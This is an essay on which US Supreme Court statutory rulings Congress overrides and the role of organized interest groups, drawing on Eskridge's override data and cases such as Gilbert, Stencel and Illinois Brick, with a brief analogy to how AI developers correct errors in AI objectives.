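# Interest groups and the correction of judicial errors: which rulings legislatures reverse, and whether corrections to AI objectives follow the same pattern

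## How a legislature reverses a court's reading of a statute

When people disagree about how a statute, a law passed by a legislature, applies to them, courts decide what it means. A legislature that dislikes a court's reading can pass a new statute to reverse or modify it, which legal scholars call an override. Congress overrides only a small share of the US Supreme Court's rulings, and scholars disagree about what sets those rulings apart. One view is that Congress responds more to organized complaint than to the harm a ruling does. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar problem, because they must decide which of a system's mistakes to correct and may hear from only some of the people it harms.

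### Why the meaning of a statute stays open

Judges start from the words of a statute, but they usually have other evidence of its meaning to consider. Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, recorded what the justices relied on in each ruling that Congress later overrode. Their sources included the plain meaning of a phrase, its fit with the rest of the act, the legislative history (the committee reports and debates that led to the law), earlier rulings, and the view of the federal agency that administers the program. The justices also used "canons," or rules of thumb for doubtful cases. One canon is the rule of lenity, under which a judge reads an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Two careful judges can weigh these sources differently and reach opposite results.

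The difficulty is greatest when a case arises that the legislators never imagined. In 1968 and again in 1974, the Supreme Court had to decide whether cable television companies infringed copyright by relaying broadcasters' programs. The governing statute dated from 1909, when nobody in Congress had a view about cable television, so historical research could not have recovered one. The Court sided largely with the cable companies, and Congress overrode those rulings in the Copyright Act of 1976. The Court faced the same problem with home video recorders in 1984, when it remarked that Congress had "not plainly marked our course."

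Congress can replace a court's reading of a statute because the statute is Congress's own text. An ordinary statute cannot reverse a ruling on the Constitution. The justices cite this difference as a reason to leave their old statutory rulings in place. *The Conscious Congress*, by Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo, quotes the Court's remark in *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015) that "critics of our ruling can take their objections across the street," meaning to Congress. How well that works depends on which critics are able to take their objections there.

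### What counts as an override

The usual definition of such a reversal comes from a 1991 study by the legal scholar William Eskridge. The study also compared how different losing groups (those whose interests a ruling harms, whether or not they were parties to the case) fared in Congress. The definition has three parts, and an invented case shows how they differ. Suppose Congress requires a license for every boat on a federal lake. An inspector fines a woman who lives there in an unlicensed floating cabin, and the Supreme Court upholds the fine because it reads "boat" to mean anything that floats and carries people.

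- Congress could overrule the holding, which is the point of law the Court announced. It might redefine "boat" as a craft built for travel, and the Court's definition would be gone.
- Congress could change the result while leaving the Court's definition alone. It might exempt any craft that serves as someone's home. The cabin would still be a boat, but its owner would win.
- Congress could change only later cases. It might exempt swimming rafts, for example. The cabin's owner would still lose, but the owner of a raft, who would have lost under the Court's reasoning, would now win.

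Using this definition, Christiansen and Eskridge found 286 overrides of 275 Supreme Court decisions between 1967 and 2011, or roughly six decisions a year, though the pace fell sharply after 1998. The 1991 study had relied on committee reports that mentioned a ruling. For the newer count, they also checked the later history of every Supreme Court decision from 1964 to 2010 in a legal database and followed up each note that a statute had superseded the decision. About half of these notes did not point to actual overrides. They acknowledge they must have missed a few overrides.

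The count is also somewhat broader than "knowingly" suggests. James Buatti and Richard Hasen objected that it includes statutes that displaced a ruling by accident, and they would count only those in which Congress expressly addressed the case. Christiansen and colleagues replied that Congress is hundreds of people, that its collective awareness is almost impossible to establish, and that the balance of power depends on whose rule prevails in the end. Their reply is reasonable for measuring how much power Congress has over the Court, but less satisfactory for explaining what moves Congress to act, because a statute that displaced a ruling by accident cannot have been a response to anyone's complaint about that ruling.

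### From a loss in court to a new law

An override normally takes five steps. Someone notices the ruling, a committee holds a hearing, staff draft a bill, both chambers pass it, and the president signs it. Outside groups can act at each step.

Congress does not have to take up a ruling just because it was wrong. Somebody has to bring it to a legislator's attention, most likely those who have just lost, such as the party's lawyers, a trade association, a union, or a federal agency whose reading the Court rejected. Mobilization, an injured group's organized effort to get a ruling changed through lobbying, testimony, publicity or complaint, begins at this point.

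A legislative committee then usually examines the ruling in a hearing. Interest groups, including those that won in court, can supply witnesses and evidence. Christiansen and Eskridge found that business leaders testified on overrides more often than anyone else outside the executive branch. Some of the overrides they studied never came up at a hearing in either chamber.

Drafting is harder for outsiders to observe. Agencies, especially the Department of Justice, work with congressional staff on the wording, and private groups can offer their own text. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that a sponsor may act at the request of a constituent who dislikes the law as the Court has read it, without either of them mentioning the Court. If this happens often, the public record understates how much private groups do.

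The House and the Senate must then pass the same text. Many overrides are part of a much larger bill. Most of the tax overrides, for example, came in general reforms of the tax code, and the Bankruptcy Reform Act of 1978 replaced many old rulings while rewriting bankruptcy law as a whole. This probably helps groups that already have lobbyists following the larger bill. A group that is content with the Court's ruling has an easier task, because it needs to stop the bill at only one stage.

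The president can also veto the bill. After a series of Supreme Court rulings cut back protection against discrimination at work, Congress held hearings and passed a civil rights bill in 1990, which President George H. W. Bush vetoed. A revised version became the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and overrode as many as twelve decisions. The 1990 bill would have applied some of its corrections to past cases. Congress left those provisions out in 1991, and the Supreme Court later held that none of the act's overrides were retroactive, so workers can win a change in the law without getting anything for the injury that prompted it.

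The whole process can take a very long time. In 2005 Congress partly overrode a ruling on federal jurisdiction that dated from 1806.

### Three meanings of judicial error

Whether a reversal corrects a mistake depends on what it means to say that a court got a statute wrong, and people mean at least three things by this. They may mean that the court departed from what the enacting legislature meant. They may mean that its reading departs from what the current legislature wants, which can be true even if the reading was faithful when the court gave it. Or they may mean that the ruling does harm, whatever any legislature intended. Error severity, which uses this last sense, is how much harm a wrong ruling does, counting both the number of people affected and the harm to each.

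In the invented case, the Congress that passed the boat law may have meant it to cover floating cabins. The Court would then have read the law correctly. A later Congress might still prefer to exempt the cabins, and a poor woman might still lose her home because of the fine.

The record shows that Congress seldom says it is correcting a misreading. Christiansen and Eskridge went through the committee hearings and reports and classified each override by its main stated purpose:

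| Main stated purpose | Share of overrides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Updating policy | About two-thirds | The Bankruptcy Reform Act of 1978 replaced old rulings while modernizing the whole field |
| Restoring what Congress considers the correct rule | About one-fifth | The Civil Rights Act of 1991 reversed rulings that its supporters called a betrayal of earlier law |
| Clarifying confused law | Fewer than one in ten | A 2009 statute settled the scope of the money-laundering law after the justices failed to produce a majority opinion |

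In the updating group, Congress typically treated an old ruling like an old statute that no longer suited current conditions or values. It usually did not suggest that the justices had done their job badly. The restorative overrides get most of the publicity, and most of them concern civil rights and discrimination.

These figures are based on what supporters said, and a sponsor who wants a quiet, bipartisan vote will prefer to talk about modernization. The classification also required judgment, as Christiansen and Eskridge concede. Even so, the gap between two-thirds and one-fifth is wide. To close it, supporters would have to have described many overrides as modernization when they meant to rebuke the court.

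An override does not necessarily reduce harm. In 1996 Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which restricted habeas corpus, the procedure prisoners use to ask a federal court whether their detention is lawful. The act contained fourteen overrides, and Christiansen and Eskridge judged that only one was meant to correct a bad interpretation. Congress justified the other thirteen on policy grounds, in a political climate hostile to prisoners' lawsuits even when the prisoner claimed to be innocent. The act brought the law closer to what Congress then wanted, but it probably made matters worse for prisoners with good claims. A count of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how many harmful rulings Congress has fixed.

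### Who raises the alarm

If an override usually starts with a complaint, it matters a good deal who is able to complain. The standard account comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in a large group will not necessarily act together to advance a common interest, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that they would. Everyone in the group benefits from a favorable law, including those who did nothing to obtain it, so each member does better to leave the work to others.

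Whether one member of a group would fund a campaign for a new law alone depends on the size of the group. If *n* identical members would gain a total of *V* from the law, each member's share is *V/n*, and one member will pay the campaign's whole cost *C* only if *V/n* is greater than *C*. Olson (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *collective action*, compares groups of two, ten and a million. Suppose the law is worth $10 million and the campaign costs $500,000. Two firms would gain $5 million each, so either could sensibly pay for the campaign alone, and they could easily bargain over sharing the bill. Ten firms would gain $1 million each, which is still enough for one to pay alone. A million consumers would gain $10 each. They could fund the campaign with 50 cents apiece, but no single contribution would decide whether it succeeded, and those who gave nothing would get the $10 anyway.

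Some large groups do organize. Olson argues that they do so by offering "selective incentives," rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals and its help against malpractice suits, and Olson considered its lobbying power a by-product of those services. Groups without such incentives tend to stay silent. Olson's examples include consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers.

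His examples include two kinds of group. Consumers and taxpayers are diffuse groups, in which many people each bear a small or uncertain part of a harm and no organization acts for them on it. Migrant farm workers are closer to an unrepresented group, whose members cannot press a complaint or are ignored when they do, and the harm to each of them may be severe.

Olson thought his theory fitted economic groups better than others, since people also join causes out of conviction. This limits its use here, because the restorative overrides cluster in civil rights, where large movements organized around far more than their members' private gains. The theory should work better for tax, bankruptcy and copyright, where the losers can usually estimate how much money the ruling cost them.

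Olson's theory concerns the people who complain, and McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) add an account of how legislators respond. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* distinguishes two ways in which Congress can supervise federal agencies. In police-patrol oversight, legislators search for problems on their own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait for injured parties to report a problem. Congress has tended to prefer fire alarms, according to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), which cites Morris Fiorina's point that routine checking takes members time and effort and earns them few votes. Answering an alarm is more rewarding because it lets a committee show interest groups and constituents that it is on their side, as MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note. They add that committees also spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, so Congress uses police patrols too.

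The distinction between patrols and fire alarms comes from work on agencies, but it applies fairly well to courts. Bankruptcy looks like a fire-alarm field, because the Supreme Court regularly interprets the code and, according to Christiansen and Eskridge, the losing interests just as regularly take their case to Congress. Tax is closer to a patrol, because the tax-writing committees follow the case law closely. A patrol can find a harm that nobody has reported, if the committee looks in the right place, but a fire alarm works only for people who know that a ruling has hurt them and can get someone in Congress to listen.

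AI developers face a version of the same problem. An AI objective is what a system is trained or instructed to pursue, including its reward signals (the scores that training pushes the system to increase) and its written behavior rules. Developers often derive the reward signals from preference data, which are human judgments of which AI output is better. Like the legislators of 1909, the people who write the rules and judge the outputs cannot foresee every case. In an unforeseen case, the system may satisfy the objective and still do something they never wanted. Someone must then notice the error, trace it to the objective and change the rules or the training. A developer can do this without the approval of two chambers and a president, so the correction may be much quicker than an override. But the error may be harder to notice, because a court publishes its ruling with reasons, while an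 AI system's error may appear only in scattered conversations whose participants don't know that others had the same problem.

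## The view that organized complaint decides which rulings are reversed

On this view, organized complaint decides which rulings Congress reverses. If legislators learn about most rulings from the people who lost, and only some losers can reach them, then Congress may reverse one ruling but not another that does equal harm, because the two rulings hurt different people.

Most of the evidence comes from Eskridge's 1991 study, *Overriding Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions*. Its main finding was that Congress often overrode the Court. The legal scholar Amanda Frost recalls in *Academic highlight* that this surprised almost everyone at the time. Eskridge had much less data on which losing groups got their way, and those data support some parts of the complaint view better than others.

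### How Eskridge compared the rulings

Using committee reports on bills enacted between 1967 and 1990, Eskridge found that Congress had overridden 121 Supreme Court decisions, or about ten per two-year Congress. Christiansen and Eskridge cite this count in their follow-up.

A list of overrides cannot explain why Congress chose those rulings, because it leaves out the ones Congress let stand. Eskridge therefore also assembled a comparison set of 275 statutory decisions from the Court's annual Terms of 1977 to 1983. This set is different from the 275 overridden decisions found in the later study. Congressional committees examined 105 of the decisions (about 38%) in hearings, and Congress passed laws overriding 18 (6.5%).

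Eskridge identified the losing group in each decision, which takes some judgment. For example, if the Court makes it harder to sue companies that fix prices, the plaintiff might be a single shop, but shoppers in general also lose.

The design has two limits. Eskridge's search ended in 1990, so Congress had only about seven years to respond to the latest rulings in the comparison set. Any group that needs decades to build support will look weaker than it is. Eskridge also did not rate how serious each error was. The number of people in the losing group is only a rough proxy for severity, since a ruling may cost millions of people a few cents each or cause a few people to lose their homes.

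### Which losers got an override

The groups in Eskridge's comparison set fared very differently:

| Losing group | Rulings against it | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized workers | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Federal government | 24 | 5 | 21% |
| State and local government | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Racial minorities | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Organized business | 54 | 1 | 1.9% |
| Diffuse citizenry | 77 | 1 | 1.3% |
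| The poor | 7 | 0 | 0% |

The table omits several smaller categories as well as criminal defendants.

The best case for the complaint view comes from combining some of these rows. Governments, unions and business all have permanent staff who can follow the Court's work and bring complaints to Congress. Together they lost 118 times and won 11 overrides, a rate of 9.3%. Diffuse citizens and the poor, who mostly lack such staff, lost 84 times and won one override, a rate of 1.2%. If Congress had chosen rulings without regard to who lost, a gap at least this large in favor of the organized groups would appear only about 1.3% of the time.

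The low ranking of diffuse citizens is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that Congress corrects the most harmful rulings. They lost more often than any other group in the table, and rulings against them presumably affect the most people, so they should rank near the top if Congress responds to the number of people harmed. A defender of Congress could reply that most of these rulings did too little harm to each person to deserve a new law. Eskridge's figures cannot settle this because they do not measure the harm to each person.

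Business is a bigger problem for the complaint view. Few groups are better organized, and if Olson's theory is right that small groups with large stakes act together most easily, business should win often. Yet it won one override in 54 losses, hardly better than diffuse citizens. Governments and unions account for almost all of the organized groups' advantage.

### Hearings are easier to get than laws

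Business did better at getting hearings. Committees scrutinized 24 of the 54 rulings against business, or 44%, and 24 of the 77 rulings against diffuse citizens, or 31%. To see where the two groups differ, it helps to split the chance of an override into two parts:

chance of an override = chance of scrutiny × chance of an override once a committee has looked

This assumes that a committee examined each overridden ruling before the override, which is usual but not universal. The final rate is 24/54 × 1/24 for business and 24/77 × 1/24 for diffuse citizens. Both groups had one override for every 24 rulings that a committee examined, so the small difference in their final rates comes entirely from the share of rulings that got hearings.

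How well a group is organized therefore predicts whether legislators pay attention to its complaint better than it predicts whether they reverse the ruling. One plausible reason is that a committee can hold a hearing by itself and get credit with the group that complained, even if no bill follows. Passing a bill means overcoming opposition from those who prefer the Court's reading. When a company loses in court, the winner is often organized too, and may be a federal agency, a union or another company.

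Even the evidence on hearings is not conclusive. If business and diffuse citizens had the same chance of a hearing, a gap at least this large in favor of business would still appear about one time in eleven. The gap fits with other evidence that organized losers are better at getting noticed, but it is weak support on its own.

Diffuse citizens got more attention than a strict version of the complaint view would predict. Committees examined nearly a third of the rulings against them, even though they had no organization acting for them. Some of those hearings may have happened because a consumer organization or a state official took up the cause, and others because a legislator was interested. Members of a diffuse group therefore do not always need to lobby for themselves before a committee will look at their problem.

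### How much the small numbers can bear

The table contains so few overrides that one or two different decisions by Congress could change much of it. An exact test counts the possible outcomes directly, so it does not need a large sample. It gives an idea of which differences are too large to be due to chance.

Take the federal government and diffuse citizens. Together they lost 101 times, and Congress overrode six of those rulings. Five of the six were government losses, although the government had only 24 of the 101. Suppose that Congress had drawn the six at random. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* rulings from *n*, the probability that at least five would be government losses is

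[C(24, 5) × C(77, 1) + C(24, 6)] / C(101, 6) = 3,407,404 / 1,267,339,920 ≈ 0.003

So the federal government very probably did have a better chance than diffuse citizens. But seven groups make 21 pairs, and searching them all for the largest gap raises the chance of finding a big one by luck. The test also treats every override as a separate decision, even though one statute can override several rulings. If two or three of the government's five overrides came in the same act, the evidence is weaker than calculated.

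The same test shows no clear difference between business and diffuse citizens. Each group won one override, and random selection would give business at least one of the two about 66% of the time. But two overrides are too few to show that Congress treated the groups alike. Business succeeded once in 54 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fraction of 1% to 10%. The range for diffuse citizens extends to about 7%. Business could therefore have had several times the chance of diffuse citizens, or a smaller chance.

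Counting unions together with business does not strengthen the evidence much. These private organized groups won three overrides in 60 losses, compared with one in 84 for diffuse citizens and the poor. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The data therefore support a narrower claim than the complaint view makes, which is that governments win overrides more often than unorganized people do. Whether private organization brings a similar advantage remains uncertain.

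The poor had only seven losses, too few to conclude much from the fact that Congress overrode none of them, even though this is the figure in the table that best fits the idea that Congress ignores people who cannot lobby. If the poor had enjoyed the same override rate as the federal government, about 21%, there would still have been roughly a one in five chance of no overrides. At the average rate for the whole comparison set, the chance would have been about 62%. Organized workers won overrides of two of their six losses, and that high rate calls for the same caution.

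Eskridge's accounts of individual rulings show more about what groups did than further statistical analysis of this table would. He says groups put a ruling on the congressional agenda, keep it there, and block bills that would undo their victories in court.

### Putting a ruling on the agenda

A study of the federal appeals courts shows how many rulings can go unnoticed in Congress. In 1988, according to Robert Katzmann, four judges on the D.C. appeals court, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, backed an inquiry into what happened in Congress to opinions that pointed out flaws in statutes. The flaws were mostly drafting problems, such as ambiguous terms or a missing effective date. The judges turned to Frank Coffin, a federal judge, and Katzmann, then a professor at Georgetown.

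Katzmann found that staff on the committees responsible for the relevant statutes were unaware of 12 of 15 significant appeals court rulings. The sample is small, but even a cautious estimate would put the share that staff missed at about half or more.

*Mechanism for Statutory Housekeeping*, which drew on asking staff directly, describes them as poorly informed about technical rulings but more likely to know about rulings on broad policy questions, or those that "a losing party with clout had asked Congress to undo." These exceptions matter most for the complaint view, and the second is close to a direct statement of it. But staff also knew about some rulings because the policy at stake was important, so complaint was not the only way to get their attention.

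Supreme Court rulings are better known than appeals court rulings. Congressional committees scrutinized 105 of the 275 in Eskridge's comparison set, and newspapers cover many of the Court's decisions the day they come out. Being organized probably helps the losing side more when the ruling comes from an appeals court, because often nobody else will tell Congress about it.

Coffin and Katzmann also tried to address the problem. *Interbranch Information Sharing* describes a pilot project in the early 1990s in which the Washington appeals court's chief staff counsel sent opinions about technical flaws in statutes to officials in both chambers. Other appeals courts later joined. Because judges report the flaws, a flaw can reach Congress even if the losing party is poor or has no lobbyist. Lawyers in each chamber's drafting office mark the relevant passage and send the opinion to the responsible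 committee. But the project has stayed small. According to U.S. Courts, the judiciary's website, nine appeals courts sent 52 opinions between the project's revival in 2007 and 2015, including only three in 2015. The project also covers only opinions that judges choose to send, and a court is unlikely to report its own misreading of a statute.

Two cases show the difference it can make when the losing side is organized. In both, the Supreme Court narrowly interpreted the ban on job discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

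The insurance plan in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976) paid workers part of their wages while they were sick or injured, but not while pregnancy kept them from working. The Supreme Court held that this was not sex discrimination. It reasoned that the plan distinguished pregnant women from everyone else, including other women, and covered men and women for the same risks. All six federal appeals courts that had considered the question had reached the opposite conclusion.

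Unions, women's groups and civil rights organizations on the losing side almost immediately formed a coalition, the Campaign to End Discrimination Against Pregnant Workers, and asked Congress to change the law. Employers' groups opposed the bill. In October 1978, less than two years after the ruling, Congress passed the Pregnancy Discrimination Act, which defines discrimination because of pregnancy as sex discrimination.

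In *American Tobacco v. Patterson* (1982), Black workers at the company's plants in Richmond, Virginia, said that its promotion rules kept them out of better jobs. Title VII makes an exception for genuine seniority systems, which reward workers for length of service. The workers argued that the exception protected only systems that already existed when the act took effect. The Court ruled five to four that it also protected newer ones, so workers who challenged a newer system would have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate, not just that the system held back Black workers.

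Congress held no hearings on *American Tobacco*, although the ruling narrowed the same statute as *Gilbert* and could keep a worker in a worse job for years. One obvious difference is that the Black workers in *American Tobacco* had lost the support of the unions. Unions had helped lead the campaign against *Gilbert*, but seniority is among the main protections they bargain for, and the union at the Richmond plants sided with the company in the Supreme Court.

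This comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of mobilization. The only evidence that the two rulings were similarly severe is that both narrowed the same law, and nobody has measured the harm of either one. *Gilbert* may well have affected more people, since most working women could expect to become pregnant at some point. Party control also differed, with Democrats holding both chambers and the presidency in 1978 and Republicans holding the Senate and the presidency in 1982.

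Party control cannot be the whole explanation. In June 1982, months after *American Tobacco*, the same Congress strengthened the Voting Rights Act in response to a 1980 ruling that had required proof of intentional discrimination in voting cases. The legal problem was similar, and the people harmed were again largely Black Americans. Civil rights groups had made voting rights their priority and campaigned hard for the change. Even a well-organized movement can press only a few complaints at a time, so seriously harmful rulings that it passes over may get no attention.

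### Keeping a ruling on the agenda

Few bills pass the first time a member introduces them, so a group that wants an override usually has to keep asking. Even the campaign against *Gilbert*, which moved quickly, had to do this. The Senate passed its bill by a wide margin in 1977, but a dispute over whether employers would have to pay for abortions delayed the final law until the following year. A looser coalition might have broken up over that question.

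Other groups have waited far longer for a reversal. Gay immigrants had few allies in Congress when the Court ruled against them in *Boutilier v. INS* (1967), and Congress did not reverse that ruling until 1990.

But persistence does not guarantee success. A little-known example is *Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States* (1977), which began when a fighter aircraft's ejection system malfunctioned and permanently injured a National Guard pilot. The pilot sued both the government and Stencel, which had made the system. Stencel claimed that the government had supplied faulty specifications and components and should therefore reimburse it for anything it had to pay the pilot. The Court rejected this claim because an earlier ruling barred service members from suing the government over injuries connected with their service, and the justices thought that reimbursing the manufacturer would get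 around that bar.

Eskridge considered *Stencel* a minor ruling. It mattered a great deal to military contractors, but it left the pilot's own rights unchanged and affected few other people directly. Yet it led to more hearings than any other ruling he studied. This is easier to explain if committees respond to groups that keep coming back than if they respond to the number of people a ruling hurts. Military contractors are few, each could face large claims, and they deal with the government all the time.

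Congress never overrode *Stencel*, despite the hearings. An override would have moved the cost of accidents from the contractors to the federal government, giving anyone concerned about public spending a reason to object. The Court later gave contractors some help. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), it held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about but the government did not. *Boyle* did not give Stencel the reimbursement it had wanted, but it reduced the number of claims for which contractors would need reimbursement.

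*Stencel* fits the pattern for business as a whole, which won hearings on 44% of its losses and an override on fewer than 2%. The contractors could get Congress to listen largely on their own, but they needed others' support to pass a law.

### Blocking an override

Groups that won in court also have reason to organize, since they can defeat a bill by stopping it at any one stage. The Court's ruling stays in force in the meantime, so delay benefits them.

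*Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977) is the clearest example. The state of Illinois and about 700 local governments accused makers of concrete blocks of fixing prices. Masonry contractors had bought the blocks, built walls with them and passed on at least some of the extra cost to the governments, which paid for the buildings. Federal antitrust law allows victims of price-fixing to recover three times their loss. The Supreme Court held that normally only direct purchasers, such as the contractors, can sue.

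Suppose that manufacturers overcharge a contractor by $1 per block and the contractor passes on 90 cents of that to a school district, so the contractor loses 10 cents per block and the district loses 90. Under *Illinois Brick*, the contractor can sue for three times the full dollar, but the district can't recover any damages. The contractor may prefer not to sue, since it has lost little and needs to stay on good terms with its suppliers, and then the manufacturers keep the overcharge.

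The Court had reasons for its rule. In 1968 it had held that a price-fixer could not defend itself by arguing that the direct purchaser had passed on the overcharge. If later buyers could sue as well, a manufacturer might have to pay twice for the same overcharge. Courts would also have the difficult task of working out how much of each overcharge each buyer had borne. *Illinois Brick* may therefore have been a sensible ruling, and the failure to override it does not prove that Congress left a serious error in place. If severity is measured by the number of people affected, however, the ruling was important, because most consumer goods pass through a wholesaler or a retailer, which makes most shoppers indirect purchasers.

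Unlike most diffuse groups, these shoppers had powerful allies. State governments had lost the case themselves, and consumer groups joined them in asking Congress to override the ruling. Eskridge describes support for the override as broad, but business opposed it and kept it from becoming law. The ruling still stands.

Both sides were organized, and having more supporters did not decide the outcome. Companies that could be sued for triple damages had a great deal at stake, while the benefits of an override would have been spread across everyone who might later buy a price-fixed product. Olson would have expected the companies to fight harder, but his theory leaves out the state attorneys general, who could act for consumers without persuading each of them to contribute.

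More than half of the states now allow these indirect purchasers to sue under state antitrust law, and in 1989 the Supreme Court held that federal law does not prevent this. A count of overrides misses such remedies, so it may make organized complaint look less effective than it is. A group that fails in Congress can sometimes get much of what it wants elsewhere.

Blocking also makes the table of losing groups harder to interpret, because a successful block appears there only as another group's failure. If business was good at defending its court victories, this would have lowered its opponents' override rates without raising its own. The low figure for business might then be a poor measure of its influence. Testing this would require classifying each ruling by winner as well as loser, then checking whether Congress was less likely to reverse a ruling when the winners were well organized.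 With only 18 overrides in the comparison set, most cells in such a table would be empty.

### Does every override need outside support?

Eskridge also found that every override had strong support from outside Congress. This is probably the most persuasive finding for the complaint view, because if legislators often corrected rulings on their own initiative, at least a few overrides should have passed without support from an outside group.

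However, the finding covers only rulings that Congress reversed. It suggests that outside support is necessary, but in *Stencel* and *Illinois Brick* such support was not enough. To know how much support improves the odds of reversal, one would need to know how many of the rulings that Congress left alone also had strong support for a change. Some of the groups behind an override may also have joined because legislators were already interested, since lobbyists have limited time and tend to spend it on bills that might pass.

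Eskridge's method probably made outside support look more universal than it was. A committee report is most likely to discuss a ruling when somebody has complained about it. If Congress displaced a ruling while rewriting a whole area of law, the report might never mention the case. Eskridge would have missed these overrides, which the losing side was least likely to have pushed for.

A later comparison suggests that this bias is large. The law professor Richard Hasen, who also relied mainly on committee reports, found 46 overrides since 1991, while Christiansen and Eskridge's broader search found 120. According to an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, Hasen's list included 73% of the overrides that Christiansen and Eskridge classified as restorative, but only 18% of the others. The abstract concludes that when Congress makes a large rewrite of the law, it may often do so without considering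 the effect on past rulings.

Outside groups may still have pushed for those larger rewrites. But a trade association could support a new bankruptcy code without caring about each old ruling it replaced. Its complaint would then be about bankruptcy law in general, and would hardly explain why Congress reversed those particular rulings. The complaint view works best for restorative overrides, in which Congress responds to a loser's objection to a specific decision, but these are only about a fifth of all overrides.

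The complaint view also doesn't easily explain why overrides became much rarer while organized losers kept complaining. Frost quotes Hasen's conclusion that the number of overrides had "fallen off a cliff," to an average of 2.8 for each two-year Congress between 2001 and 2012. Hasen's method exaggerates the drop, for the reasons just given, but Christiansen and Eskridge also found a sharp fall after 1998 using their broader search. Interest groups kept lobbying in those years, and spending on federal lobbying rose.

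## The view that government agencies, legislators' preferences and judges' signals matter more

The decline in overrides suggests that Congress responds to more than organized complaints. Scholars have proposed that it may listen mainly to the federal government, reverse rulings its own members dislike, or respond to signals from the justices that a ruling deserves another look. None of these explanations rules out lobbying, because an agency, a legislator or a judge may be passing on a complaint that began with a private group.

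### How often the federal government gets its way

Most of the evidence on government influence comes from Christiansen and Eskridge. For each of the 275 rulings that Congress overrode, Eskridge recorded the justices' votes, their reasoning and which side won. Christiansen and a team of law students read the committee hearings and reports to find out who supported and opposed each override. The two researchers then compared the overridden rulings with 1,014 statutory decisions from 1984 to 2006, which Eskridge and Connor Raso had coded for an earlier study.

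The federal government took an explicit position on just under three-quarters of the overrides and supported 75% of those, so it openly backed a little over half of all overrides. These figures don't measure how often government support succeeds, because the set includes only overrides that became law and leaves out any failed bills the government backed.

The comparison with ordinary rulings is more informative. The government's reading prevails in almost 70% of the cases in which it offers one, but it prevailed in only about half of the cases that Congress later overrode. These shares give a rough idea of how much a government loss matters:

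relative chance of an override = (share of overridden rulings with a feature ÷ share of all rulings with it) ÷ (share of overridden rulings without it ÷ share of all rulings without it)

Congress is about 2.2 times as likely to override a ruling against the government as a ruling in its favor [(0.50 ÷ 0.31) ÷ (0.50 ÷ 0.69)].

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 allows a closer comparison, because it reversed some rulings the Department of Justice had wanted and others it considered wrong. In *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union* (1989), the Court held that a Reconstruction-era civil rights law did not cover racial harassment at work, and the department considered this a mistake. *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989) made it harder to challenge employment practices that exclude minorities when nobody can prove intent to discriminate. The department had asked for this result. Congress reversed *Patterson*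 more completely than *Wards Cove*, which courts still cite. The same coalition campaigned against both rulings, so the government's position may have limited what the campaign could win. But *Wards Cove* also raised the contentious issue of hiring quotas, which could explain the difference just as well.

Tax rulings are an exception to the usual pattern. Five large tax reforms overrode more than twenty Supreme Court decisions, most of which had favored the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Yet the IRS or the Treasury supported roughly half of these overrides and opposed only a fifth. Officials fight taxpayers in court to enforce the tax code, then help Congress give taxpayers relief. Christiansen and Eskridge think this happens because Congress and the executive branch both want to look friendly to taxpayers.

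### Whether an agency is just another lobby

Eskridge's 1991 study listed the federal government among the losing groups, alongside unions and business. This is reasonable because an agency has its own powers and budget to protect, and its officials regularly talk to congressional staff.

An agency and a private lobby may also want the same thing, which makes their influence hard to separate. After Karen Silkwood died, her father sued her employer, a maker of plutonium fuel, over her exposure to radiation. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court held by five votes to four that federal nuclear law did not prevent a state from awarding punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The nuclear industry and the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, had both argued that it did. Both then favored an override, which Congress passed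 in 1988. The industry had more money at stake and the government had better access, so either might have been decisive.

Still, an agency differs from a private lobby in two important ways. It works for a president who can veto bills, which gives legislators a reason to accommodate it even when its arguments are weak. It may also act for people who would never organize. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the laws against job discrimination, and workers who belong to no group can benefit from an override it supports.

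Nourse (2014), in *Overrides*, suggests that Congress may side with agencies because they understand what it meant better than judges do, since they work closely with Congress and know the statutes well. The restorative overrides fit this idea, since the federal government was the main loser in nearly 60% of the rulings they reversed. However, an agency that wants more power has an incentive to present its own reading as the original one, and legislators who like the result may not check that claim closely.

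Criminal law shows why an agency is an imperfect stand-in for the public. Christiansen and Eskridge found that the Department of Justice can typically get Congress's attention when a ruling narrows a criminal law, often without effective opposition. The department may well be doing what most voters want, but the burden falls on defendants and prisoners, and almost nobody in the process speaks for them.

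The government's success therefore counts against the claim that private groups decide which rulings Congress reverses, but counts less against the broader claim that Congress reverses a ruling only if someone with access to it complains. An agency may tell legislators about harms that nobody else would report, but only if its officials see those harms as part of their job.

Agencies can also get around some rulings without Congress, so a count of overrides understates their influence. Congress has overridden few rulings on energy and telecommunications, for instance. Courts tended to accept agencies' interpretations of the law in these technical fields, and an agency that lost could sometimes undo the ruling's effects by writing new rules. This depended partly on a doctrine of deference that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so agencies may now need Congress more often.

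### Why business often loses

Business representatives testified more often than anyone else outside the executive branch, yet Congress passed many overrides they opposed, largely because many overrides expanded protection against job discrimination. In other cases, businesses testified on both sides. A change in bankruptcy law, for example, can help companies in debt at the expense of their lenders, so some businesses will lose whatever Congress does.

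Christiansen and Eskridge studied only overrides that passed, so they warn that this poor record does not show that business is weak. Business may succeed mainly by keeping its court victories off the congressional agenda, and they give arbitration as an example.

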